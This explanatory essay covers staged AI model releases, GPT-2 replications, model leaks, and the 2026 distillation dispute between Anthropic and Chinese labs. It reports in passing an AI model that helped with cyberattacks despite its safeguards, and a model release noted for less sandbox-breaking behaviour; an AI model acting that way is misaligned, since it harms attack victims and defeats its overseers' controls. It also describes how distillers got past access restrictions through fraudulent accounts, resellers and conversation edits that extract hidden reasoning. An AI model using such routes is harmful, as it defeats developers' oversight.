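A matching perplexity is weaker evidence that the model could do the same harm. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text people have already written, while OpenAI worried about text the model would write itself. The quality of that text also depends on how a program picks among the probable words. Perplexity is also averaged over a whole test, so two models can score alike even if one becomes incoherent more often after a page. A matching score doesn't establish that the readers in Kreps and McCain's survey would have believed this model's stories as often as GPT-2's, or that the two models would behave alike after fine-tuning.

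None of this would have reassured OpenAI much, because a small difference in scores would hardly have mattered to a spammer. The students also put their model on Google Colab, a service for running code from a web browser, so amateurs without the hardware to run the model could generate text with it on the same day as everyone else.

The students' announcement mentions OpenAI's 774-million-parameter model, which came out on 20 August. By 29 August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) was quoting Cohen as someone who had recreated GPT-2. The rebuild therefore appeared within those nine days, a little over six months after OpenAI announced the original. OpenAI withheld its own version until November, nine to fifteen weeks after people could download a substitute.

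The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which on 20 August had cited the lack of any published full-size model as evidence that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible".

### Why Leahy held back and the Brown students did not

Leahy had first argued for publishing, partly because he thought a model like GPT-2 might push people to deal better with misinformation online. He made this argument in a post of about 11,000 words, asked readers to refute him, and spent the following days reading the replies. On 13 June he explained why he had changed his mind in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which a LessWrong post of the same title quotes at length.

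Leahy spoke for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI. They told him more about the possible dangers and how much OpenAI had debated the decision internally, which impressed him but did not convince him to hold back. The argument that moved him came from Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. As Leahy retells it, somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and researchers would need shared habits of caution before then, even though GPT-2 itself was not really the issue.

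Leahy connected this with the pressures on researchers, whose careers can depend on publishing first. If colleagues mock or overtake anyone who delays a release for safety reasons, people will stop delaying. He therefore wanted researchers to respect one another's safety concerns, even those that later turned out to be wrong. He deferred to OpenAI's caution without really sharing its assessment of GPT-2, since he still stood by most of his original argument about the model.

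His model was weak, so he had little reason to publish it anyway. In the *Addendum* he argued that it might still do a little harm, because somebody could continue training it and save much of the computing power needed for a better model. Publishing would also have undermined his message about caution.

One LessWrong commenter called Leahy's gesture purely symbolic, since his model was worse than what OpenAI had already released, and suspected that he had chosen the option that made him look best after an embarrassing result. The post's author replied that someone mainly after status might have given in after an hour of friendly attention from OpenAI, and Leahy had not. Another commenter thought a cooperative person would have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum, but Shlegeris later confirmed that he would not have spoken to Leahy if the plan had been private.

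Gokaslan and Cohen argued that a delay protects people only if the model is hard to rebuild, and they had just rebuilt it as newcomers. They believed an "overwhelming number" of others could do the same, so releasing one more copy would make little difference to misusers but would give defenders a tool. This is a good argument about well-equipped groups, but a weaker one about everyone else. The two students had free use of computing power worth tens of thousands of dollars and a university department around them, which a lone spammer would have lacked.

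The LessWrong post had praised Leahy for avoiding what the philosopher Nick Bostrom described as the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each take the same step alone, the one least worried about it decides for all. If six groups can each publish a model and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, there is about a 53% chance that all six will. OpenAI knew of more than five groups by August, so Leahy's restraint alone could not achieve much.

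### Comparable models from other laboratories

Leahy and the Brown group deliberately copied GPT-2. Other developers were building large text generators to their own designs or for their own purposes, and their work would probably have ended OpenAI's lead even if no student had wanted to copy GPT-2.

GROVER came first, in May. OpenAI's August announcement also listed HAIM, a text generator from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. AI21 released only a version with 345 million parameters, about the size of the GPT-2 and GROVER models already available. That month, researchers at Nvidia reported training a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's largest. By November, the software company Salesforce had released CTRL, a large language model that gave users more control over the text it generated.

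For some months these developers showed more restraint than OpenAI might have expected. AI21 matched the sizes that others had already published, and Hugging Face decided against releasing its large conversational model based on GPT-2. But caution did not always delay release. Solaiman and colleagues note that Salesforce published CTRL after a review process developed with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profit groups, and released an analysis of the social effects alongside it. OpenAI had joined the same effort to agree on publication norms. Two laboratories can weigh risks by the same procedure and still reach different decisions, and one release is enough to give the public a comparable model.

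### Releasing a generator to help detect its text

The Brown students based their case for publishing partly on GROVER's results. GROVER's developers had trained models to write fake news and then fine-tuned them to recognise it, and the largest one identified text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. The idea is that a generator has learned which words it is likely to produce, so it can detect text that follows those likelihoods too closely. The developers concluded that laboratories should release large generators to help defenders. Cohen went further, telling MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

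OpenAI agreed that release had benefits but replied that it also "enables misuse itself" and that people can get past the defences. Anyone who downloads the generator can use it to build a detector or to write spam.

The research that Solaiman and colleagues collected partly supports each side. A group at Facebook found that detectors worked well on text from other generators of similar size trained on similar data, but much worse when the data differed. This supports the students, because defenders who expect to face GPT-2 are better off practising on something very close to it. In OpenAI's own tests, however, a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model that is not designed to write text, was consistently more accurate than one built on a GPT-2 model of equal capacity, which counts against GROVER's approach. Defenders would then not need the generator itself, only plenty of its output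 to train on, which OpenAI had been supplying since May.

This does not cover altered generators. When Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, GROVER detected only a small percentage of the resulting text, although it almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated. To prepare for altered versions, defenders have to make some themselves, which requires the weights. Cohen's argument is strongest here, but so is OpenAI's reply, since extremists would need the same weights to alter the model.

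The rebuild did help detection in one way that neither side had predicted. Facebook used the students' dataset, a reconstruction of the text that OpenAI wouldn't publish, in developing RoBERTa, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). OpenAI then built its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa. The dataset has also outlasted the model it was made for. For part of early 2023 it was the most downloaded of about 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face, with some 1.2 million downloads in February alone. Gokaslan and Cohen strongly suspected that the surge came from interest in language models prompted by new chatbots. Gokaslan thought the dataset had become a standard one because OpenAI never released its own.

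### Security through obscurity

In computer security, "security through obscurity" means a defence that works only as long as attackers don't know how a system is built. In the report that accompanied the final release, Solaiman and colleagues conceded that OpenAI could no longer rely on such a defence. The company had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, so motivated people could reproduce the results even if it withheld the largest one.

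By that reasoning, OpenAI had given up much of the obscurity on 14 February, when it published the paper and the smallest model. Anyone rebuilding GPT-2 still had to get the details of training right, which Leahy failed to do at his first attempt, and to cover the cost of the hardware, which Google had waived for both groups of students. Neither obstacle would have stopped a government for long, and OpenAI was aware that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

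AVID (2023), a database of vulnerabilities in AI systems, lists the Brown rebuild as proof that a bad actor with sufficient skill and computing power could have made the model before OpenAI released it. The students did show that this was possible, but OpenAI had found no sign that any bad actor had tried.

OpenAI completed the stages anyway as a test case for later developers. Clark, then its policy director, had explained the reasoning to MIT Technology Review in August. He expected people building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) to need many past examples of how to handle risky research. Because AI had none, he thought OpenAI had to produce them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but wondered whether the fanfare was warranted. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful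 for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that other developers would now see it as an option.

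## Leaks, rival releases and distillation

For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI staged access rather than the release of the weights. The company kept the weights on its own servers and, in June 2020, began letting selected developers and researchers send requests to the model through an API.

### What OpenAI could do with an API

The first stage was a private beta for a small group of users. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how staff reviewed what customers planned to build and how the company capped the amount of text they could generate and how fast. In November 2021, 17 months after the trial began, OpenAI dropped the waiting list in the countries it served.

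OpenAI could also test whether a restriction worked. It initially limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot with a few customers showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk. Zelikman had made a similar argument in 2019, when he imagined thousands of short, varied comments.

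The bigger change was that OpenAI could now see what people did with its model. It had looked for misuse of GPT-2 by reading public forums and found none. By March 2022, it had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing things the company had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI did not publish statistics on these cases, and nobody knows how many it missed. They are still much better evidence than the forum searches produced, and they make it less reassuring that those searches found no misuse of GPT-2.

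An API also changes what a developer withholds, from the model itself to unsupervised use of it. Once OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, most people who wanted to use the model could, but OpenAI could monitor them and cut them off. Those still without access were people who wanted to use such a model unsupervised, including everyone OpenAI had banned. A spammer among them could make do with a weaker model, as long as it wrote passable adverts and nobody monitored its use.

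### How long the restrictions lasted

The table lists five restricted systems and what outsiders could use instead. Each interval runs from the start of restricted access to when the substitute appeared.

| Original and its restriction | Substitute | Interval | Did it equal the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: API only, June 2020 | GPT-J, June 2021 | 12 months | No |
| | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | Roughly, but researchers had to apply for it |
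| | BLOOM, July 2022 | 25 months | Generally not in English |
| DALL·E 2: waiting list, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4 months | Close enough for most uses, and easier to misuse |
| LLaMA: approved researchers only, February 2023 | A leaked copy, March 2023 | 1 week | Yes, it was the same model |
| AlphaFold 3: website only, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | Yes, on one standard test |
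| o1: hosted, with its reasoning hidden, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | In mathematics and programming, but not in factual knowledge |

GPT-J came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Connor Leahy co-founded in 2020, a year after he decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The model had six billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and performed about as well as a version of GPT-3 of the same size. EleutherAI released the weights, the code and the training data. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind its API, but Solaiman notes that EleutherAI's testing software allowed people to work them out from the models' answers.

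Meta's OPT-175B was the closest match to GPT-3, but it was open only to applicants. Anyone could download BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 46 languages, but it was usually weaker in English. Two years after GPT-3, then, the public still had no freely available model that was about as good.

By then OpenAI had also fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions, and it reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred the resulting InstructGPT models to the original. A provider can replace the model behind its API at any time, so a rival that matches the model described in the paper may still lag the one customers are using.

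### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. The company had removed much violent and sexual material from the training images, and its rules and filters were meant to stop people from making such pictures or faking photographs of politicians.

Stability AI, a London company, also began releasing Stable Diffusion in stages. It offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. The leak did Stability AI little harm, since it published the weights itself that August, but OpenAI lost its protected period. The following month OpenAI removed DALL·E 2's waiting list, crediting better filters. Competition may have sped up the decision, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

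Users argued over whether Stable Diffusion or the original made better pictures, but Stable Diffusion was the better tool for making a fake photograph of a politician or a sexual image of a real person. It ran on a good home computer, its filter was simple to remove, and nobody could close the user's account.

### LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, only to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The leak went further than Solaiman's worry that vetted researchers would pass files on to colleagues, because one unauthorised copy made the weights available to anyone.

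Meta sent takedown requests to some websites that hosted the files. In July it released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

LLaMA only continued text, which made it awkward to use as an assistant. Ten days after the leak, researchers at Stanford University published Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and good answers. They had used one of OpenAI's hosted models to write the examples, and the writing and fine-tuning together cost less than $600. Anyone with the leaked weights could then do the same. Meta had not designed its vetting, nor OpenAI its API, with the other company's model in mind.

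### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes proteins form with other molecules, which is useful for designing drugs. When DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the code and weights. Scientists could run the model on a website that limited the number of predictions per day, excluded commercial work and accepted only a few drug-like molecules. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to find drugs, so the restrictions had a commercial purpose as well as any safety purpose.

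More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. The paper already contained pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the program in near-ordinary language, and several groups started building their own versions from it. The Chinese company Baidu released its version in August. In September the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. The company reported that Chai-1 succeeded on 77% of cases in a standard test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3.

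DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in November, as it had promised, but only for non-commercial use, and academics had to request the weights. The same month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, which was also open to commercial use. Drug companies were not allowed to use AlphaFold 3, so they gained more from substitutes such as Boltz-1.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

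OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. Customers could use the model from September 2024, but OpenAI showed them only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage among other factors. It didn't explain in detail how it had trained the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its weights, a description of the training method and permission to train other models on its outputs. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from an American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for o1, but scored only 30% on short factual questions, compared with 47% for o1. R1 was therefore a good substitute for o1 in mathematics but a poor one for looking up facts. It also showed users its full reasoning, which OpenAI had withheld for o1.

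The last two intervals are much shorter than GPT-3's, but these cases aren't a fair sample of restricted systems, because each is well known partly for having been overtaken. The substitutes also came about in different ways. Chai-1 required a good description of the original and a capable team, whereas the LLaMA leak required only one person willing to break the rules. OpenAI suspected that R1's developers had trained it partly on outputs from OpenAI's own API.

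### Why an API gives imitators training material

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gave to every possible answer. The term now covers training one model on another's outputs more generally. An API customer usually sees only the finished text, but can still collect many requests and answers and train another model to produce similar answers, much as if human experts had written the originals.

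Distillation weakens Shevlane's argument that an API keeps the information in a model from its users, because every useful answer contains a little of what the model has learned. A customer who buys enough answers can use them to train another model.

DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, by training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of R1's size, solved 72.6% of the problems in the mathematics contest. DeepSeek owned the teacher and chose the examples carefully, so an outsider would probably do worse with the same number of examples.

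Imitators particularly want a model's reasoning, because it shows the student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. They can also have the teacher model grade the student's attempts. Distillation can transfer selected skills to a model that is cheaper to run. But it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation.

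A developer also can't easily recognise a distiller from a single request. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. An ordinary customer might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

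### What the developers alleged

In January 2025, days after R1 appeared, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model. It gave no details of its evidence. A year later, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

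Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most figures. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so companies there had to go through intermediaries. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two US senators that people affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raised the number of accused companies to seven.

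| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April |
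| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | None | No count |

These figures measure traffic, and not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic itself says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers, which Moonshot did almost 300,000 times in ten days. A company that does this saves the cost of answering and gets training material, but its number of exchanges then partly reflects how much its customers used its service.

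SenseTime allegedly bought records of conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the conversations that passed through it. If this is true, banning a laboratory's own accounts is not enough to prevent distillation, because the laboratory can get the answers that other people's accounts received.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the market behind this. Resellers register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers, forge identity documents and sometimes recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person. Their customers include professors, students and hobbyists who just want to use Claude and pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Selling records of these customers' conversations is one way to finance the discount.

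The American government took up the complaint in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports the accusation by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning that named six companies. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation forms the core of these companies' development strategy, a much stronger claim than saying the companies used it.

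### How good the evidence is

Anthropic said in February that it had linked the accounts to each company through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and MiniMax redirected nearly half of that traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

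This is reasonably specific, and a company inventing a story would have little reason to include details that the accused could disprove. But Anthropic holds the account records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, since its June letter asked Congress to penalise its Chinese competitors and further restrict their access to chips, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports.

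Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to The Straits Times, these describe researchers using American models to write answers and code for training Chinese ones, companies building software to automate the process, and the Chinese government encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper. The documents are good evidence that the practice is common in China, but they don't establish that a particular company ran thousands of fake accounts.

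Neither source establishes how much the resulting models gained from the collected answers. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, and only the accused companies could do this for their own models.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most disputed case is that of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot presented on 16 July 2026. Within days, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

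Some public evidence suggested that K3 had learned from Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a report in Russian, mentions a widely shared screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers to questions about its identity. A model trained on Claude's answers might well do this, but so might one trained on ordinary web pages, which by 2026 contained many conversations that people had copied from Claude.

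The dates weaken the claim about Fable in particular. Anthropic released Fable in June, only about five weeks before K3 came out. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who said that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May. That is only a rumour, but Anthropic's September report also gives Kratsios's claim little support. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it described Zhipu as the company trying to copy Fable. Anthropic also said that the customer requests Moonshot forwarded in its ten-day example went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models.

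The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers better than the claim that K3 was distilled from Fable. Kratsios may have had other information, but he didn't include it in his statement. Researchers interviewed by the South China Morning Post also pointed to the lack of evidence, and some mentioned K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

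### What the accused answered

Moonshot told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, another Reuters report, treats this as a denial of distillation. Moonshot's statement doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can improve a model's design and also fine-tune it on answers from another company's model.

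Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

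China's Commerce Ministry said in September that the American allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, so calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At private meetings in July, Chinese officials had told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitment, according to an American official quoted by The Straits Times.

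Distillation itself is legal and common, as the ministry says, and neither Anthropic nor Kratsios disputes this. They object to the scale, the secrecy and the use of fake accounts. Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to build competing models, and a company that obeyed this rule would not have needed thousands of fake identities.

The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss when it concerns data, because the companies that complain of others training on their models' output trained those models on a great deal of other people's text. Several music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and one of the claims covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic argues that this was fair use. A court could accept that defence and still find against a distiller for breach of contract.

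### Does a distilled model equal its teacher?

Kimi K3 did well on general tests. The Insider reports that it beat the previous leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several, including programming tests, and trailed only their newest ones. It did much worse at attacking computer systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, and it never took full control. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, did so for 20 of them.

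The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Claude's safeguards block advanced requests of this kind, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few useful examples, and a model trained on it would learn to program but not to carry out attacks. If so, a developer can withhold one dangerous skill even while imitators copy the model's other skills.

The test results can't confirm this idea. Moonshot may have put little effort into this skill, in which case K3 would have scored just as badly without distillation. The idea is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own research, which reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning helps in every subject. Both effects may exist. K3 was, after all, better at these attacks than the previous best open-weight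 model, and its own safeguards didn't stop it from helping.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems, gave up because of the model's stricter safeguards, and switched to a rival company's model and an older Claude model that its staff considered easier to collect from. A safeguard on one model therefore mostly affects which model an imitator copies, unless all developers at the same level adopt something similar.

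### What the countermeasures cost honest users

Developers have responded by checking customers more closely and giving them less to copy. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers had used those routes most. But a company would want to make access easy for these groups, which include researchers who look for a model's faults.

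Claude now shows a summary of its internal reasoning before responding, as o1 did from the start. A summary is less useful than the full reasoning for training another model, but also for a customer who wants to check how the model reached an answer.

A further measure affects developers who build software on Claude. The API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that programs may no longer change the earlier parts of a conversation around that reasoning, because distillers did so to extract the reasoning. Ordinary programs that make such changes, for example to shorten a long conversation or add a tool partway through, now get an error until their developers rewrite them. Developers can have the reasoning removed instead, but the model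 may then produce significantly more text, which they pay for.

Anthropic first applied the rule only to accounts created after the end of August 2026, where it saw most of the abuse. It extended the rule to everyone with the next version of Fable. It also offered replacement tools for the most common legitimate edits, so adapting may take many developers a few days. No one has published a count of how many programs broke.

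People who reported being wrongly blocked by Fable's safeguards were often describing its cybersecurity filters, not its defences against distillation. Those defences are also easy to confuse with separate safeguards that made Fable less helpful to people developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of these safeguards, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users can see when Anthropic intervenes against distillation, but they could not see these safeguards, so an honest researcher who got a poor answer could not know whether the model had failed or had been deliberately made less helpful.

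### Whether the countermeasures work

Anthropic says the techniques it used in Fable's November version cut the amount of data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, and it can only cover collection that Anthropic detects. A 90% reduction from 151 million exchanges would still leave about 15 million, many times the number of examples DeepSeek needed to train its small models.

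There are signs that the measures hurt, however. Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. According to The Business Times, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Zhipu instead released a smaller model that month, built on one it already had. New American limits on renting advanced chips abroad took effect in the same weeks and threatened to delay GLM-5.5 further. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that the safeguards and the chip limits affect different stages of the work. Companies mostly use other models' answers in the later training that refines a model, so losing them delays intermediate releases first, while a shortage of chips delays the next flagship.

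Uren had predicted in July that anything short of an outright ban would have a limited effect, because resellers make too much money to give up. American export controls had briefly cut off access to Fable and Mythos earlier that summer. He thought the controls probably would have prevented distillation, but only by preventing nearly everyone from using the models.

Restricting a model to approved customers offers some protection against distillation. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had never opened to the general public. It may have missed some, since a company trying to avoid detection would send fewer requests to a closely watched model. But distillation requires a great many answers, and a few hundred vetted organisations are much easier to watch than thousands of anonymous accounts.

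## What a delay is worth when others can build the same system

Substitutes for GPT-3 took one to two years to arrive, while LLaMA leaked within a week. A developer that holds back a model can't know in advance which case its own will resemble. Solaiman and colleagues admit that OpenAI was unsure, before it announced GPT-2, whether other laboratories would publish similar systems or how soon. Afterwards, OpenAI mostly failed to find out how far attempts to copy the model had got. The following calculation uses invented numbers to help show which of these unknowns matter most.

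### How long the protection lasts

Suppose a developer would release its system R months after deciding to withhold it, and a comparable open-weight system appears after A months. The protected period is the smaller of the two:

protected period = min(R, A)

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model about nine months after announcing it, but Brown students published their replication, OpenGPT-2, after a little over six months. The protected period ended then, and would have ended then even if OpenAI had planned to wait two years.

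The developer chooses R, but A depends on everyone else. Suppose n groups are building comparable systems independently, and each group that is still working has the same chance of finishing in any given month. Their completion times then follow an exponential distribution. If each group takes m months on average, the chance that a given group is still working after t months is e^(−t/m). The chance that all n groups are still working is e^(−nt/m), the same as for a single group that averages m/n months. The first group therefore finishes after m/n months on average. If six groups average 24 months each, the first substitute would appear after 4 months on average.

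If six rivals are each expected to need about two years to build the same system, the chance that none of them has finished after nine months is only about 11%. A developer who considers each rival separately could therefore wrongly think a nine-month delay is safe. Planning a longer delay hardly helps. In this example, the protected period averages 4 × (1 − e^(−R/4)) months, where R is the planned delay in months. That is 3.6 months for a planned delay of nine months and 4.0 months for a planned delay of eighteen.

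Real builders are not independent. They share methods, as when the Brown students borrowed GROVER's training code. If one group publishes code that cuts everyone's average build time from 24 months to 12, the first substitute arrives after 2 months on average. Builders also share obstacles. If all six must wait six months for somebody to publish a missing method before they can start, the first substitute arrives after 10 months on average. In the extreme case, all six depend on the same things so completely that they finish together, after an average of 24 months, the same as a single builder. The developer's wait is then longer but less predictable, and six substitutes appear at once when it ends.

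The calculation also has to exclude groups that would keep their systems private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. If only three of the six groups would release their weights, the expected wait doubles to 8 months.

### How much defenders can do in that time

Suppose the danger comes from fixable flaws, and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every 3 months. After t months, they have fixed a share 1 − 2^(−t/3) of the flaws. The table compares this with a slower defence that fixes half of the remaining flaws every 36 months.

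| Protected period | Share fixed, halving every 3 months | Share fixed, halving every 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 37% | 4% |
| 4 months | 60% | 7% |
| 10 months | 90% | 18% |

The three-month figure is an assumption. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks, but we can't infer from this how fast they would work through a large backlog of flaws.

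Under the faster rate, a program with 1,000 flaws would have about 400 left after 4 months and 100 after 10. An attacker may need only one. Fixing 90% of the flaws therefore removes less than 90% of the risk, unless the remaining ones are much harder to find or use.

Uncertainty about A somewhat reduces the share of flaws that defenders can expect to fix before the first substitute arrives. If it arrives after exactly 4 months, they will have fixed 60% of the flaws by then. If its arrival time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 4 months, they will have fixed about 48% on average. Defenders fix the most flaws in the earliest months, so they lose more when a substitute comes early than they gain when it comes late.

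### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The two halving rates stand for two kinds of problem that people debating GPT-2 often treated as one. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker before they tell the public. OpenAI's critics also drew comparisons with computer security. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in that field often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI had waited several. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce published CTRL, he wrote that they did carry dangers and that researchers therefore needed access to them, as in information security.

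Shevlane and Dafoe doubted the comparison. They asked whether publishing research would do more to help people misuse it or to help them prevent misuse.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another, and on whether they can use it. Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to have produced it. The zone is different for each part of a release. A scientific insight helps capable groups that came close to finding it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, since an expert could rewrite it from the paper, and the weights help anyone who couldn't afford to train the model.

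Defenders also gain less from publication if they would have made the discovery themselves. To benefit, they need people to work on a solution, a problem that can be solved, and an easy way to distribute the fix. Software meets these conditions well, because a patch removes the flaw completely and computers often install it automatically. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the building's whole lock system. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps defenders even less, because it doesn't show anyone how to protect against nuclear weapons.

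Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse was more like a flaw in physical locks than a flaw in software, which an update can often fix. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up and which no update can change. Software might be able to detect an artificial voice, but using it could mean monitoring ordinary calls and wrongly flagging some. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When GROVER's developers discarded the generated articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, at least until the developers retrained the detector on many of them.

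They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

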